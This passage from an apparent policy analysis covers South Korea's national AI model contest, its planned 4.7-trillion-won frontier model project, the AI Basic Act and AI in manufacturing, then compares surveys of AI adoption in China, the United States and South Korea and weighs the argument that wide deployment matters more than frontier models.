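Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores. The ministry had promised a decision within 15 days, and by October only the three other teams remained in the contest, so the objection evidently failed. Some people had also suspected teams of tuning their models to the published tests. An (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* ("120 billion won in GPU support for three 'national team' AI developers"), reported that the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check and that the firm found no evidence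 of systematic memorization or overfitting. The ministry also included the public in the evaluation, drawing 200 volunteers at random from about 1,400 applicants. Of these, 185 completed the task, and Ryu said their 10 points did not change who was eliminated.

Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for the second half of 2026, which would cost some 40 billion won to rent. The ministry plans to name two finalists in February 2027, after earlier aiming for the end of this year. Each finalist should then have 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

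The contest has drawn criticism for more than Motif's exit. In August, Yoo (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 선발전, 또 바뀐다?* ("Is the 'national team AI' contest changing again?") that the ministry had already changed the selection format and scoring criteria and was reconsidering the whole method, because beating other South Korean companies doesn't make a model competitive abroad. Ryu later conceded that elimination had stigmatized the losing companies, though he thought limited resources had made the intense competition unavoidable.

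### A second, much larger model project

In October 2026 the government announced a separate project to build a frontier model, starting in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state would invest 4.7 trillion won, including about 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion for training data. The total is almost nine times the cost of the existing contest. Ryu said the preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April had moved the global competition into a completely different phase, and that the teams in the contest had told the ministry they needed a project of this size to compete at the frontier. The teams were not neutral advisers, but they were probably right about the scale needed.

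The state will take equity in exchange for the chips so that the public shares in any returns. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the ministry first meant to have the contest's two finalists build the frontier model. Giving a company 1,000 GPUs was acceptable, but giving it 10,000 or more would have looked like favoritism, so the ministry decided on a new tender and an equity stake.

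That did not satisfy Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker. He argued that a company with 16 trillion won of capital, about 5 trillion from the state and 11 trillion from private investors, could become a monopoly for a favored group. He also argued that the government might pressure companies to supply the private share. Seo (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"* ("Bae: frontier AI was not a presidential order"), reported that Park complained the ministry had not handed over even the document that first proposed the project. Bae replied that the ministry had submitted everything it had formally recorded. He had not yet decided whether to set up a special-purpose company.

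The ministry expected to hold the tender after parliament passed the budget and possibly name a winner by February, according to ifeng's *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型* (2026) ("South Korea plans 4.7 trillion won program to develop frontier models from March"), which cites Reuters. Single companies, consortia and special-purpose companies can apply, and the government hopes start-ups and universities will take leading roles.

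Even at this price, South Korea would have far less computing power than the largest builders. Nvidia's specifications suggest that a Vera Rubin GPU does roughly eight times as much 8-bit work as an H100. Ten thousand of them would therefore have about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger data center today, and less than a tenth as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2. The comparison with Horinger is encouraging because China's leading developers have built strong models with scarce chips. The South Korean government also says it aims to rival the best Chinese open models, which is a more realistic target than the best American ones.

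### AI transformation on the factory floor

Officials started the AI Autonomous Manufacturing Anchor Project in 2024, before Lee took office, with the aim of having 500 "AI factories" by 2030. Lee's government has built on it with its manufacturing strategy. The final 2027 government research budget allocates 4 trillion won to AI, including physical AI, data center technology and AI transformation (AX) in manufacturing, according to Jeong (2026), in *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정* ("Government research budget for next year set at 39.4 trillion won").

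Chang summarizes a 2024 study by Noh and colleagues that shows what such a factory might look like. One case is an unnamed company that makes multilayer ceramic capacitors, components that steady the electric current in phones and cars. Workers used to inspect the capacitors by eye. A phone can contain hundreds of them, many smaller than a grain of rice, so the work is tiring and some flaws are nearly invisible. The company installed a deep learning system, which is trained on images to recognize defects and then checks each new part.

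The number of inspectors fell from between 20 and 30 to two or three. Existing workers moved to tasks such as managing the AI system and analyzing its data, which engineers used to do and which require considerable retraining. In the factories the researchers studied, workers mainly used AI as a reference, so a person could still overrule it. Chang expects larger changes in employment once the systems are reliable enough that nobody needs to overrule them.

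A steelmaker in the same study used AI to improve the supply of molten iron and to automate tapping, which is draining metal from a furnace. These changes reduced waiting time and made quality more consistent. Unlike the gain at the capacitor plant, the benefit comes mostly from using expensive equipment better, not from employing fewer people.

Neither case required a frontier model. An image classifier that a company trains on its own capacitors is a small, specialized system, and the scarce input is thousands of labeled photographs of good and bad parts. The companies also had good reasons to install AI anyway, so their cases are weak evidence that the government's 500 factories will see the same results. A smaller supplier with fewer inspectors would save much less but still have to pay for cameras, data and someone who understands the software.

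Robots are harder to build than defect detectors because handling unfamiliar objects requires more general abilities. The science ministry plans to develop a general foundation model for physical AI and a system for collecting and sharing the data to train it. Building models and applying them in industry could support each other here, because factories would supply data that foreign laboratories can't easily get and then become the model's first customers.

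Chang also gives a demographic reason for AX. South Korea is aging quickly, and automation could eventually make up for its shrinking workforce. In the short term, automation may hurt young people, since companies that expect AI to improve are hiring fewer of them.

AX also extends to the public through "AI for Everyone", a service that would give all residents access to chatbots and agents based on domestic models. The ministry proposed 250 billion won for it and in August chose three groups, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT, to run it. An official said the money would cover the rental of about 2,000 B200 GPUs, which could serve 10 million users a day. The project guarantees a use for sovereign models even if people prefer foreign products.

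### The AI Basic Act

South Korea also has a general AI law, which the United States and China lack. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act applies to companies that develop AI or use it to offer products and services, including foreign companies whose systems affect South Korean users. It exempts AI used solely for national defense or security. Someone who only uses an AI product, such as an illustrator working with an image generator, generally has no duties under the act.

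The strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in fields listed in the law. The listed fields include health care, energy, drinking water, nuclear power, transport, hiring, loan decisions, student assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. A company that offers such a system must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep people in charge of it and document these measures.

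The law also requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and to label generated content, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. Under the government's decree, this duty applies to models that used at least 10^26 computing operations in training and meet further tests of how advanced and risky they are. A training run on the frontier project's 10,000 chips could probably pass the computing threshold within a couple of months, so the state may soon part-own a developer subject to this duty. Large foreign providers must also appoint a representative in South Korea.

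The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (a little over $20,000) for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative or disobeying a corrective order. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so a company that breaks the rules in December 2026 is unlikely to pay anything. For a large AI company, the reputational damage from a public corrective order would matter much more than the fine.

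South Korea's single law is easier to follow than China's separate rules for particular uses or the differing state laws in the United States, but it will have little effect on AX. The law doesn't list manufacturing as a high-impact field, and a capacitor plant that uses AI to inspect its own parts isn't selling an AI service. Like the Chinese rules, the South Korean law leaves most factory AI to ordinary safety regulation.

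### What China's plan means for South Korean industry

South Korean commentators pay attention to AI Plus largely because China and South Korea sell many of the same products. Chinese shipyards win more new orders than South Korean ones. CATL and BYD together make more than half of the world's electric vehicle batteries, well ahead of LG Energy Solution, Samsung SDI and SK On combined. China is the world's largest car exporter, and it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots each year. China was gaining in all of these industries before AI Plus existed, so South Korean companies would face this competition even if the policy failed.

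AI could still make things worse for South Korean manufacturers, which often charge more than Chinese rivals and justify it with better quality. An inspection system that catches nearly every defect, or a model that predicts how a weld will age, would help a mediocre factory more than an excellent one. If Chinese battery makers adopted such systems widely, South Korean companies would lose some of their quality advantage while the price difference remained. South Korean companies can buy similar systems, though, so the outcome depends on how quickly each side installs them.

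Memory is the main exception to this rivalry. Samsung and SK hynix lead the world in high-bandwidth memory, one of the components that Huawei most lacks. American export rules limit what they can sell to China, but demand elsewhere has been strong enough to transform the government's finances. Memory is also a hedge for South Korea whether frontier models or wide adoption matters more, since training a frontier model and running a cheap model for millions of people both require a lot of it. However, scarcity in China could give Chinese memory makers a protected home market in which to improve, as it has for Chinese AI chip makers.

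Ha argued that South Korea could not beat China in everything but could compete on trust, because middle powers now choose AI suppliers partly by which country poses less risk of dependence. He thought they might accept a South Korean product that was slightly more expensive or slightly less capable. The difference would have to be small. A foreign hospital might pay 10 percent more for a supplier it trusts, but it probably would not accept a model that makes noticeably more mistakes.

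### Whether a middle-sized country should build, apply or do both

The best argument for South Korea building its own models is the risk of losing access to foreign ones. In June 2026, Washington temporarily restricted foreigners' use of Mythos/Fable. A month later, *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reported that fears over access to foreign models had accelerated Seoul's push to control the AI that defends its critical infrastructure. Bae announced plans in July for a domestic security model for the public sector, according to *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (Lee, 2026). When attackers can use AI to find weaknesses in a power grid, defenders need comparable AI, and a foreign government could suddenly cut off a country that relies on its models.

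This argument is much weaker for ordinary business uses. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer stops publishing new ones. A shipyard that uses cheap Chinese open-weight models for its simpler work, as the businesses in Jang Yu-mi's article do, gets most of the benefit of AI without waiting for a national champion. The main remaining objection is that companies may not be able to trust a Chinese model with sensitive work, but testing one carefully would cost far less than 4.7 trillion won.

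The contest's results can support either side. Motif's tenth place shows that a small South Korean team can get surprisingly close to the leaders for far less money than the frontier project would cost. Building models also trains engineers who can adapt foreign ones, which is useful even if few people ever use the South Korean models. But the government now admits that its original target has become harder to reach as foreign models improve, and it cut the strongest performer partly because the model was less useful in practice.

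Officials want South Korea to both build AI models and apply them, and they now describe two kinds of model-building. Bae says the contest's models will be used to spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the frontier project will address cyberattacks and scientific problems that AI could not previously solve. The contest's finalists will be able to either join the frontier project or adapt their models to particular industries.

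Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts this division will last. He told Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that once South Korea had a frontier model, companies and agencies would probably use it instead of the contest's models, and that concentrating resources on the frontier might work better. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first. He pointed out that the contest was originally meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". He also recommended upgrading existing models and not paying twice for the same datasets.

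Lee Seong-yeob assumes that the best model is also affordable for everyday work, but a manufacturer may well prefer a small model that runs on its own servers. Choi's objection is more serious. A team that starts in March 2027 and needs a year to match today's Chinese models will finish behind the Chinese models of 2028 unless it can improve faster than they do, which would take more than one purchase of 10,000 GPUs.

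The science ministry's budget favors building models more than its description of the strategy suggests. Of the 9.4 trillion won it proposes to spend on AI in 2027, 5.6 trillion is for top-tier models and technology, about three times the 1.9 trillion for services and use. Other ministries control the remaining 43 percent of government AI spending, and much of that probably supports applications, so total spending is probably less tilted toward building models. But South Korea's clearest advantages are its factories and memory chips, and the ministry in charge of AI still plans to spend far more on models than on their use.

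## What the figures show about who uses AI more

Official Chinese figures put AI's penetration rate above 80 percent in key industries but adoption at a little over 30 percent among larger manufacturers. The US Census Bureau found that about a quarter of American businesses use AI, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). China's rate is therefore either slightly higher than the US rate or more than three times as high, depending on which Chinese figure is used.

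All three figures could be accurate, because they count different things.

### How 30 percent and 80 percent can both be true

An official could truthfully publish very different AI penetration rates for the same industry. For example, an industry might have 100 firms, each with 20 production processes. If only the 30 largest firms use AI, each in one process, and they make 80 percent of the output, the rate could be 30 percent (the share of firms that use AI), 80 percent (the share of output those firms make), or 1.5 percent (the share of processes that use AI).

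The NDRC, which supplied the 80 percent figure, may have calculated it another way, such as by counting industries with at least one serious AI project. It also has not listed the "key industries", and if officials chose them partly because AI is useful there, the figure would almost inevitably be high. The targets of 70 and 90 percent for smart devices and agents have the same weakness.

The 30 percent figure is easier to interpret. It covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million, according to Xinhua's *이미 제조업 30% 이상 적용...中, AI 기술 개발과 생태계 육성에 올인* (2026) ("Over 30 percent of manufacturers already use it: China goes all in on AI"). Sales of $3 million are small by most standards, though English-language reports tend to call these firms "large". The cut-off mainly excludes workshops and family businesses.

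The American figure covers businesses in general, including restaurants and dental practices. If the Census Bureau counted only manufacturers with more than $3 million in sales, its figure could rise or fall. Excluding the smallest firms would probably raise it, but excluding computing and publishing firms, more than 60 percent of which use AI, would tend to lower it.

None of these figures measures how much a firm uses AI. Xinhua does report that China's leading smart factories use AI in more than 70 percent of their work settings, but these are showcase plants. Xinhua also acknowledged, drawing on an interview with Zhu Keli of the China Institute of New Economy, that many applications had not got past the sample-project stage before the current Five-Year Plan.

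### Why South Korean surveys disagree with each other

Several organizations have measured AI use by South Korean firms at about the same time, and their results vary greatly with the method. For 2022, a government survey found that 28 percent of firms used AI, while a second survey found 4.17 percent. Chang reports both figures in a policy paper and explains most of the difference.

The survey with the higher figure covered companies with ten or more employees and counted personal use by employees as well as official adoption, so a company could be counted as an AI user because one accountant had tried a translation tool. The survey with the lower figure covered about 15,000 companies with at least 50 employees and 300 million won of capital, and used a stricter definition of AI use. Bigger companies generally adopt AI sooner, so the higher size cut-off should have raised its figure. The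 stricter definition therefore probably accounts for the entire sevenfold gap and also outweighs the effect of company size.

A study of job advertisements counted a company as an AI adopter if it advertised for AI-related staff. By that test, about 4 percent of all South Korean businesses had adopted AI in 2023, compared with more than 40 percent of those with at least 500 employees. A survey of only big companies could therefore produce a figure ten times the national one, even if its questions were not misleading. However, the test misses companies that buy finished AI products and hire nobody to run them.

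Estimates of AI use in manufacturing, the sector the South Korean government most wants to transform, range from 3.8 percent in Chang's industry breakdown to 31 percent in the looser survey. In Chang's breakdown, the rate is 32.4 percent in information and communications and 17.8 percent in finance. A country with many software companies will therefore have a higher national rate than one with many factories, even if each industry uses AI at the same rate in both countries.

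The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, ranked South Korea first among its members for AI use by companies, at 28 percent of those with ten or more employees. The figure and the size cut-off match those of the looser survey, so the ranking probably uses that survey's data. If other members counted only official adoption, South Korea's lead would be partly due to the difference in definitions. All these results are several years old, and the share in the stricter survey had already risen to 6 percent in 2023.

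### Surveys that cover more than one country

Surveying people in different countries with the same question avoids some of these problems. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared three such studies and concluded that they contradict each other. TechNode Global has since reported on a newer one by the German consultancy MHP. The original Microsoft estimate appears in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), and the latest is in IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) ("Microsoft report: AI adoption among the world's working-age people reached 18.8 percent").

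| Study and date | Sample | Question | China | United States | South Korea | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations | Uses generative AI | 83% | 65% | – | CSIS |
| National Information Society Agency and Pew, August–October 2024 | People | Has used generative AI | – | 33% | 33% | Chang |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents, by region | Uses AI regularly for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) | – | CSIS |
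| Bank of Korea, August 2025 | Workers | Has used generative AI for work | – | 26.5% | 51.8% | Chang |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People aged 15–64, estimated from device data | Used a generative AI product in the period | 15.4% | 26.3% | – | Campus Technology |
| MHP, 2026 | More than 1,200 industrial companies in several markets | Uses AI in manufacturing | 71% | 57% | – | TechNode Global |
| Microsoft, second quarter of 2026 | As in the earlier Microsoft estimate | As in the earlier Microsoft estimate | – | 33.0% | 40.6% | IT之家 |

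China leads in the two surveys of companies and trails in Microsoft's estimate for individuals, while McKinsey found the two regions level. These results can all be correct, because a company counts as an adopter whether 5 percent of its staff use AI or all of them do. A country can therefore have more companies using AI but fewer people using it. SAS and Coleman Parkes found the United States slightly ahead in the share of organizations that had fully implemented generative AI, even though China was 18 percentage points ahead in the share using it at all.

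CSIS cites McKinsey figures showing that 25 percent of respondents in Greater China and 15 percent in North America use AI regularly for work, while 31 and 42 percent use it for both work and personal purposes. These add up to the totals of 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America, so the 25 and 15 percent must be people who use AI only for work. CSIS later writes that people in Greater China make more use of AI for non-commercial purposes, but its figures show the opposite, at least among people who also use AI at work.

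MHP's survey figures are more than double the official ones in both countries. The consultancy found 71 percent of Chinese industrial companies using AI in manufacturing, compared with an official figure of just over 30 percent. It found 57 percent of American ones doing so, compared with a quarter of all businesses in the Census data. Companies that answer a long questionnaire about digital technology are probably bigger and keener on it than average. If this bias is similar in the two countries, the Chinese lead could be real even though both levels are too high.

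China's real lead may be smaller than 14 points. India came second in the same survey at 61 percent, ahead of the United States, and it seems unlikely that ordinary Indian factories use AI more than American ones. On MHP's broader measure of industrial digitalization, China leads by only three points, 72 percent to 69. The gap was larger for digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines or processes. In logistics, 84 percent of Chinese companies and 61 percent of American ones reported at least partial use of them, but partial use could mean anything from simulating one forklift route to modeling an entire warehouse.

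American companies also don't always use American AI. CSIS gives the example of Airbnb, which relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

### Working through the Microsoft estimate

Microsoft's series is the most widely cited comparison of individuals, and it is also the one most often used to argue that the United States is ahead. To turn its shares into numbers of people, one multiplies each by the country's population aged 15 to 64. The figures in CSIS imply about 977 million such people in China and 220 million in the United States:

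- China: 15.4 percent of 977 million is about 150.4 million users.
- United States: 26.3 percent of 220 million is about 57.9 million users.

The share of working-age people using AI was 1.7 times as high in the United States as in China, but China had 4.4 times as many working-age people and therefore about 2.6 times as many users. A company that learns from its customers' questions benefits from having more users, while AI's effect on output per worker depends more on the share of people using it.

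The American share has risen since then. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 31.3 percent, and it reached 33.0 percent in the second quarter, or about 73 million people on the same population figure. The United States remained 21st of 147 economies, which MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) treated as a stall.

News reports of the newer editions give no Chinese share, but China is not among the 25 leading economies in the first-quarter table, which ends with Italy at 30.2 percent, so it was still behind the United States by Microsoft's measure. China would now need a share of about 19 percent to keep its 2.6-to-one advantage in users, but only 7.4 percent to have more users than the United States. It would therefore still have more users even if Microsoft's estimate for China were off by half.

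The estimate could easily be off by that much. Microsoft starts from anonymous usage data on its own products and adjusts for the market shares of different devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Campus Technology reports that the original data came from more than a billion Windows devices. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further adjustment for use on mobile phones. The method works best where many people use AI on Windows computers, and worst where they mostly use domestic apps on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimate for China is more uncertain because Microsoft has limited coverage in parts of the country.

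User numbers for one Chinese product suggest that 15.4 percent is too low for 2026. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, more than twice the 150 million that Microsoft's original share implies for all AI products combined. Use may simply have grown quickly since 2025. Doubao's users would equal about 35 percent of China's working-age population, though some are probably children, pensioners or people counted twice because they have two devices. Even without a third of them, Doubao alone would reach nearly 24 percent. The American lead in the share of people who use AI may therefore be much smaller than Microsoft's figures suggest, and may have disappeared.

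The share also counts someone who asks one question in the period the same as someone who works with an AI system all day. Misra and colleagues found that the share rises strongly with a country's GDP, so China would probably trail the United States even if the two governments had the same AI policies.

South Korea's rise is more striking than either country's. Microsoft put South Korea's share at 37.1 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up 43.2 percent from the first half of 2025, which implies a share of about 26 percent at that time. South Korea was level with the United States then and is now more than seven points ahead. It climbed to 12th place in the second quarter, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The earlier tie fits the 2024 survey, in which a third of people in each country had used generative AI.

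Microsoft attributes part of the rise to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than its predecessors. If that is right, an improvement in a foreign frontier model did more for AI use in South Korea than any domestic model did at the time. The Bank of Korea's survey suggests that South Korean workers also spend more time using AI, five to seven hours a week compared with 0.5 to 2.2 hours in the United States. Chang cautions that results vary with when the survey is run and who runs it, and the wide range in the US figures suggests that surveys don't measure hours very well.

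### What AI developers in the two countries work on

On 17 August 2026 the American research organization RAND published *AI Development in the United States and China*, a study of 1,181 companies. The study covers companies that make AI, not those that use it, though some Chinese coverage presented it as evidence about use. It would include a company that trained an inspection system, for example, but not the steelworks that bought it. RAND explains in the introduction, reproduced in Zhou's *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (2026), that most claims about the two industries rest on a few famous companies and on government plans, and that it wanted to test those claims on a much larger group.

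The report drew 26,629 candidates from databases of careers, scientific papers and patents and from lists of AI companies. According to Liu Yiyang's Chinese adaptation for the magazine Wenhua Zongheng, it kept only for-profit companies headquartered in the United States or China that had developed, trained or released AI themselves, and it required direct evidence such as a named model or a technical paper. It excluded companies that only install other people's models or only supply compute or data. This left 743 American companies and 438 Chinese ones.

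Language models did most of the sorting of companies. 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* ("RAND went through 1,181 Chinese and American AI companies and found the real difference", 2026) reports that the researchers rejected any company for which the model's reasoning contained a word such as "possibly" or "seems". AI search agents, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then ran about 30 searches on each remaining company to record what it does.

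The American and Chinese companies look similar in some ways. In each country, 19 percent of them build foundation models. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, are the most common architecture, with 28 percent of the American companies and 27 percent of the Chinese ones using them. In each country, 19 percent use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, but the American companies mostly use it to improve the answers of language models and the Chinese ones to control robots, vehicles and production lines.

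The products differ much more. The company counts below are rough conversions of RAND's percentages, assuming each percentage applies to the whole sample.

| Type of company | United States | China | Approximate number, US | Approximate number, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 453 | 114 |
| Serves health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Serves manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
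| Serves transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Serves energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Makes ground robots | 16% | 24% | 119 | 105 |
| Works on autonomous driving | 7% | 14% | 52 | 61 |
| Makes humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |

The share of AI developers that serve manufacturing is about twice as high in China as in the United States, but the numbers of companies are much closer. The United States has nearly as many AI developers that serve factories as China, about as many in transport, and slightly more that make ground robots. Its percentages are lower because it also has several hundred software companies. China has several times as many developers only in humanoid robots. American manufacturers therefore do not clearly have fewer AI suppliers to choose from, although the data do not include the size of these companies or the quality of what they sell.

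Chinese companies that develop AI are also more likely than American ones to belong to a diversified group (56.6 percent against 28.8 percent) and to build AI mainly for their parent company's own use (16 percent against 10 percent). A power company or bank that develops a system for itself may not announce it, so RAND treats several of its Chinese counts as minimums. The dataset also excludes universities and government institutes.

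The evidence of similar architectures is weaker than it looks because the researchers could not determine the architecture for 56 percent of the American companies or 68 percent of the Chinese ones. If the transformer figures of 28 percent for American companies and 27 percent for Chinese ones are shares of all companies, as they seem to be, then transformers account for about 64 percent of the American companies with a known architecture and 84 percent of the Chinese ones. That could mean Chinese developers depend on transformers more, or only that companies with transformers are more willing to publish technical details.

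虎嗅网 argues from the similarity that Beijing's plans have little effect on technical choices, since the government promotes brain-inspired computing, yet Chinese companies are no more likely to work on it. In its view, companies apply AI to whatever is scarce and valuable in their own country, which is doctors' time in the United States and better production lines in China. This is a sensible explanation of the industry differences, but the data are only a weak test of what the plans achieved because two-thirds of the Chinese architectures are unknown.

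The search agents also relied mainly on English-language sources, which favors American companies, and their information dates from January and February 2026. People checked the agents' work for only 25 companies, and the researchers kept only the characteristics on which people and agents agreed more than 90 percent of the time. In a sample of 25, that allows at most two mismatches, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about a quarter. Errors of that size would not easily produce a gap as wide as 61 against 26 percent for software-only companies, but they could matter a lot for humanoid robots, where the American figure represents about 15 companies.

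### Why robots are a poor measure of AI

China's lead in factory robots is much clearer than its lead in AI. It had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation in 2024, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment and influence* notes that China also accounted for 54 percent of the world's new installations that year, up from 51.1 percent in 2023, while American installations fell.

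Most of the five-to-one difference comes from China's larger working-age population. On the population figures above, China has about 21 industrial robots per 10,000 working-age people and the United States about 18. The usual measure, robot density, is based on the number of manufacturing workers instead. South Korea has far fewer people than either country, but Chang describes its robot density as world-leading. It would therefore rank ahead of China by density, even though China has far more robots in total than either of the other countries.

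Neither ranking measures AI use. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of programmed movements, so a welding arm from 2012 counts in the stock even if it contains no AI. The South Korean capacitor maker that replaced most of its human inspectors with a deep learning system used AI heavily but may not have bought any robots. Robot numbers also depend on a country's mix of industries, since car and electronics plants need many more robots than hospitals or insurance companies, which can still be large users of AI.

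Prices and subsidies also affect the numbers. *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* (2026), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favors support for American technology companies, reports that American businesses have been slower to adopt robots and that Beijing subsidizes companies that automate. It describes many Chinese robots as 80 percent as good as the best foreign ones but much cheaper. A factory owner who buys a cheap, subsidized robot has made a reasonable decision about labor costs that may have nothing to do with AI.

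Humanoid robots do depend on AI, but there are still very few of them. Manufacturers shipped about 19,100 worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, and Chinese companies made over 97 percent of them, according to OODA Loop's *China Humanoid Makers Hold 97% of Global Shipments, Report Says*. That worldwide total is less than 1 percent of China's stock of industrial robots. The shipment figures also don't measure who uses the robots or for what. China's industry minister said the country introduced more than 300 types of humanoid robot in 2025, over half the world's total, RTHK reported, but the number of types doesn't measure how many robots are doing useful work.

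Robots may still matter to the future of AI in factories, because a plant that already has robots, sensors and digital records can add AI more cheaply than one that works by hand. China and South Korea therefore probably have an advantage in preparing for physical AI. The United States has a comparable advantage in office work, because its companies use cloud computing more widely and can add AI to software they already rent. CSIS considers China's relatively low cloud use an obstacle to spreading AI.

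### Which comparisons hold

China almost certainly has more people who use AI than the United States. This would be true even if Microsoft had overestimated the Chinese share by a factor of two, and Doubao's user numbers suggest that Microsoft underestimated it. It is also fairly certain that a larger share of people use AI in South Korea than in the United States, because Microsoft applied the same method to both countries and has good coverage in each, and the Bank of Korea's survey of workers supports this.

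It is much less certain whether a larger share of Americans than of Chinese people use AI. The evidence for an American lead comes mostly from a company whose data covers American computers well but Chinese phones poorly.

The figures do not support ranking China and the United States on AI use across all businesses. The NDRC's 80 percent is not comparable with the Census Bureau's 25 percent, and even 30 percent against 25 percent does not establish a narrow Chinese lead. Manufacturing is a partial exception, because MHP's survey and Chinese developers' concentration on industrial products both suggest that Chinese factories lead American ones in AI use, though probably by less than 14 points. South Korean manufacturing is harder to place, because the surveys by company size and definition are old and the results reported so far do not include South Korean answers to MHP's question.

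A better comparison would come from asking manufacturers above the same size in all three countries how many of their processes would stop or slow down if they switched off their AI. This would distinguish a plant that depends on AI from one with a single AI inspection camera, but it would not show whether the investment had paid off.

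## The argument that wide deployment decides the competition

Several prominent Americans want Washington to worry less about having the best models and more about using them. CSIS cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who argue that AGI is distracting American technology firms. It also cites Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations, who asks whether the country is "racing toward the wrong finish line". In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, says that the end game is diffusion, not model performance or AGI.

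The argument needs four premises:

1. General-purpose technologies enrich the countries that spread them best.
2. Models somewhat behind the frontier are good enough for most work.
3. A government can speed up the spread.
4. Use produces data and skill that improve the next products.

The first three would make wide deployment valuable, but a rival could catch up later by installing the same products. Only the fourth gives a reason for an early lead to last.

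### Whether the best users of a technology come out ahead

The first premise comes from the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. Ding thinks a great power's rise depended more on how widely it used a general-purpose technology than on its dominance of a "leading sector", the explanation scholars had often given. A leading sector is a new and fast-growing industry, such as textiles or chemicals once were. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that technologies have a significant effect only when they reach their potential users.

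Ding's evidence is mostly historical. Britain led the first industrial revolution by mechanizing many industries. In the second, German scientists made the celebrated breakthroughs in chemistry, but American factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts on a much larger scale, and American productivity pulled ahead. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading sectors, so the older theory predicted that it would overtake the United States. It didn't, which Ding attributes to computers spreading through more of the American economy.

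Ding attributes these differences largely to what he calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that produce many engineers who can apply a technology as well as a few who can invent it. Examples include mechanics' institutes with evening lectures in Britain and computer science degrees in the computer age.

Japan may have fallen behind for other reasons. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a discussion of the book in the journal Asia Policy, David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy and later failed to make needed reforms. Ding replies that Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of the American figure in the early 1990s, higher than China's share today of about 65 percent. This answers Kang's point about population but not his point about reform. Because there are only three industrial revolutions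 to study, it is hard to tell whether Japan fell behind because it used computers too little or because of its other economic problems.

Daniel Drezner points to a more practical difficulty, which is that a general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity. If AI follows that pattern, adoption rates in 2026 may be a poor guide to which economy will be stronger in 2030.

AI might also spread differently from electricity. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether it is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. People had to rewire factories for electric motors, but an AI agent can write some of the software that connects it to a company's systems. In that case, a country with better models would need fewer engineers to spread them, and the first premise would start to favor that country.

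There are early signs of this. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 32 percent of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. But writing software is only part of the work. An agent can't easily persuade a plant manager to reorganize a production line, and it can't supply ten years of maintenance records if nobody kept them.

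### Why Ding's theory need not favor China

Ding himself expects the United States to do well. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", because it was much better at producing innovations than at spreading them. To measure this, he sorted the indicators in the Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion groups. For example, he counted research spending by a country's top companies as innovation and links between businesses and universities as diffusion. The table shows the main figures from his testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023).

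| Measure | China | United States | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|
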